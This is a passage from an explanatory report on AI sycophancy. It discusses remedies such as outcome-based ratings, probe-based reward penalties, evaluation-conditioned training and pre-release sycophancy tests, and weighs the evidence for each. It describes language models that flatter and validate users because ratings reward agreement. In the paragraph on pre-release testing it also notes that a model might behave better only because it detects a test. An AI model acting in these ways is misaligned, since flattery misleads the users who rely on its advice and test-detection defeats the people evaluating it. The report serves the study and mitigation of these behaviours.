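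Finding enough outcomes shouldn't be hard. A company would need about 290 known outcomes per version to distinguish the running example's independent model, which is right 80% of the time, from one that is right 70% of the time. If users learned the right answer only one time in ten, that would take about 2,900 questions per version, which is very few for a popular chatbot. But the outcomes would come mostly from subjects such as programming and homework, so a model could learn to be independent about code and still be sycophantic when users ask about their marriages.

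For questions that never get a clear answer, people other than the user could rate the advice. In the study of quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, the Reddit community would have marked down about half of the models' replies to posters it had judged to be in the wrong. But strangers know less about the situation than the user does, and users may not want them reading about it. Strangers' ratings in existing preference datasets also slightly favor validation.

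Companies can also correct the reward used in training. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research center CHAI, describes work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman on sycophancy that preference training doesn't discourage enough. A linear probe is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, and its output can serve as a penalty on the reward. If ratings favor agreement by 0.20, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the advantage. But the probe must distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement, or the penalty will teach the model to contradict users who are right.

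*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model how easily its rater is swayed by agreement. In its toy version, a model judges whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem is correct. If the answer is wrong, approving it earns a reward of *s*, the rater's suggestibility, and rejecting it earns 1. During training, *s* varies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt indicates roughly how high it is. Developers then deploy the model with a label of zero, which it never saw in training.

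At *s* = 1.5, approving everything scores best. At *s* = 0.5, approval scores better whenever the user's answer has more than a one-third chance of being right. At *s* = 0, that threshold would rise to one half, which is the threshold an honest judge should use. The method depends on the model extending this pattern to a stricter rater than any in its training data. It would let a company keep using biased ratings as long as it knew how biased they were. The bias is easy to specify for addition problems but much harder to estimate for real users.

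A company can limit the loop by testing models for sycophancy before release and refusing to release any that score above a set threshold. User approval can then push sycophancy up to that threshold but no further. OpenAI promised such tests after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. The test also needs to measure whether the model changes its answer when the user gives it good reason to, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to make the model stubborn. And it needs to resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model doesn't behave better only because it detects a test.

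### Which remedies would last

Most of the remedies with the best evidence from people haven't been tested with a sycophantic chatbot, and most of those that have reduced sycophancy in chatbots haven't been tested with people.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Would it lower users' ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting statements as questions | Three commercial models, no users | Possibly, especially when users want support |
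| Training against sycophancy | Mostly small open models, no users | Probably, if it makes advice more independent |
| Evidence chosen without regard to the user's guess | 557 people with GPT-5.1 | Unknown |
| Warnings and training for users | 60 people with GPT-4o, plus simulations | Probably not much |
| Bonuses for independent work | 180 people with an image classifier | Doesn't depend on them |
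| Several advisors | 348 people with decision trees | Unknown |
| Ratings based on outcomes or from other people | Arithmetic and indirect evidence | Replaces them |
| Sycophancy tests before release | OpenAI's commitment, no controlled comparison | Can overrule them |

A fix to the model can be undone if users dislike it. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the default, so a company that made a similar change and then chose its next version by user satisfaction would probably reverse it.

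Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more sycophancy than an ordinary model already shows, which gives some grounds for optimism. A company could therefore refuse to add more without losing approval, but it might still lose some if it reduced sycophancy below the present level. A friendlier tone might make up part of that loss, as the experiment on self-driving cars suggested.

Users who write down their own answer, turn off memory and ask a neutral question have chosen to hear an independent opinion, so they are less likely to penalize the model for giving one. But overconfident users see the least reason to take these steps, because they don't expect to be wrong. Protecting them requires a change that applies by default, which the company that develops the model has to make. The change would last longest if the company changed what it rewards before it changed the model.

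### Where outcomes correct the pair

Some joint decisions need no special remedy because people soon find out who was right. Learning the answers helped the trivia teams choose between AI systems and helped participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment ignore a model that was always wrong.

Even quick feedback takes time to work. In the running example, a user who kept careful records would need about 45 questions, including about 35 where the copying model agreed, to have a good chance of noticing that they were right 69% of the time instead of the 86% they expected. A programmer or a weather forecaster might get through that many in a week or two, but most people will never have 45 job offers to decide on.

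The outcome also has to reveal the error. The students in Bo and colleagues' study could run their programs, but a program that doesn't shuffle its data still runs and may produce a plausible score. In a quarrel, the outcome can even seem to confirm bad advice. If a user is wrongly told that a friend is hostile and treats the friend coldly, the friend may turn cold in return.

Finally, the user must learn the outcome while they can still act on it and are still willing to believe it. In the simulations of runaway conversations, a reliable test corrected a user who was 90% sure of a falsehood but not one who was 99% sure. In the Illinois case, the court answered clearly and quickly, but by then, according to the insurer, the woman had already fired her lawyers.
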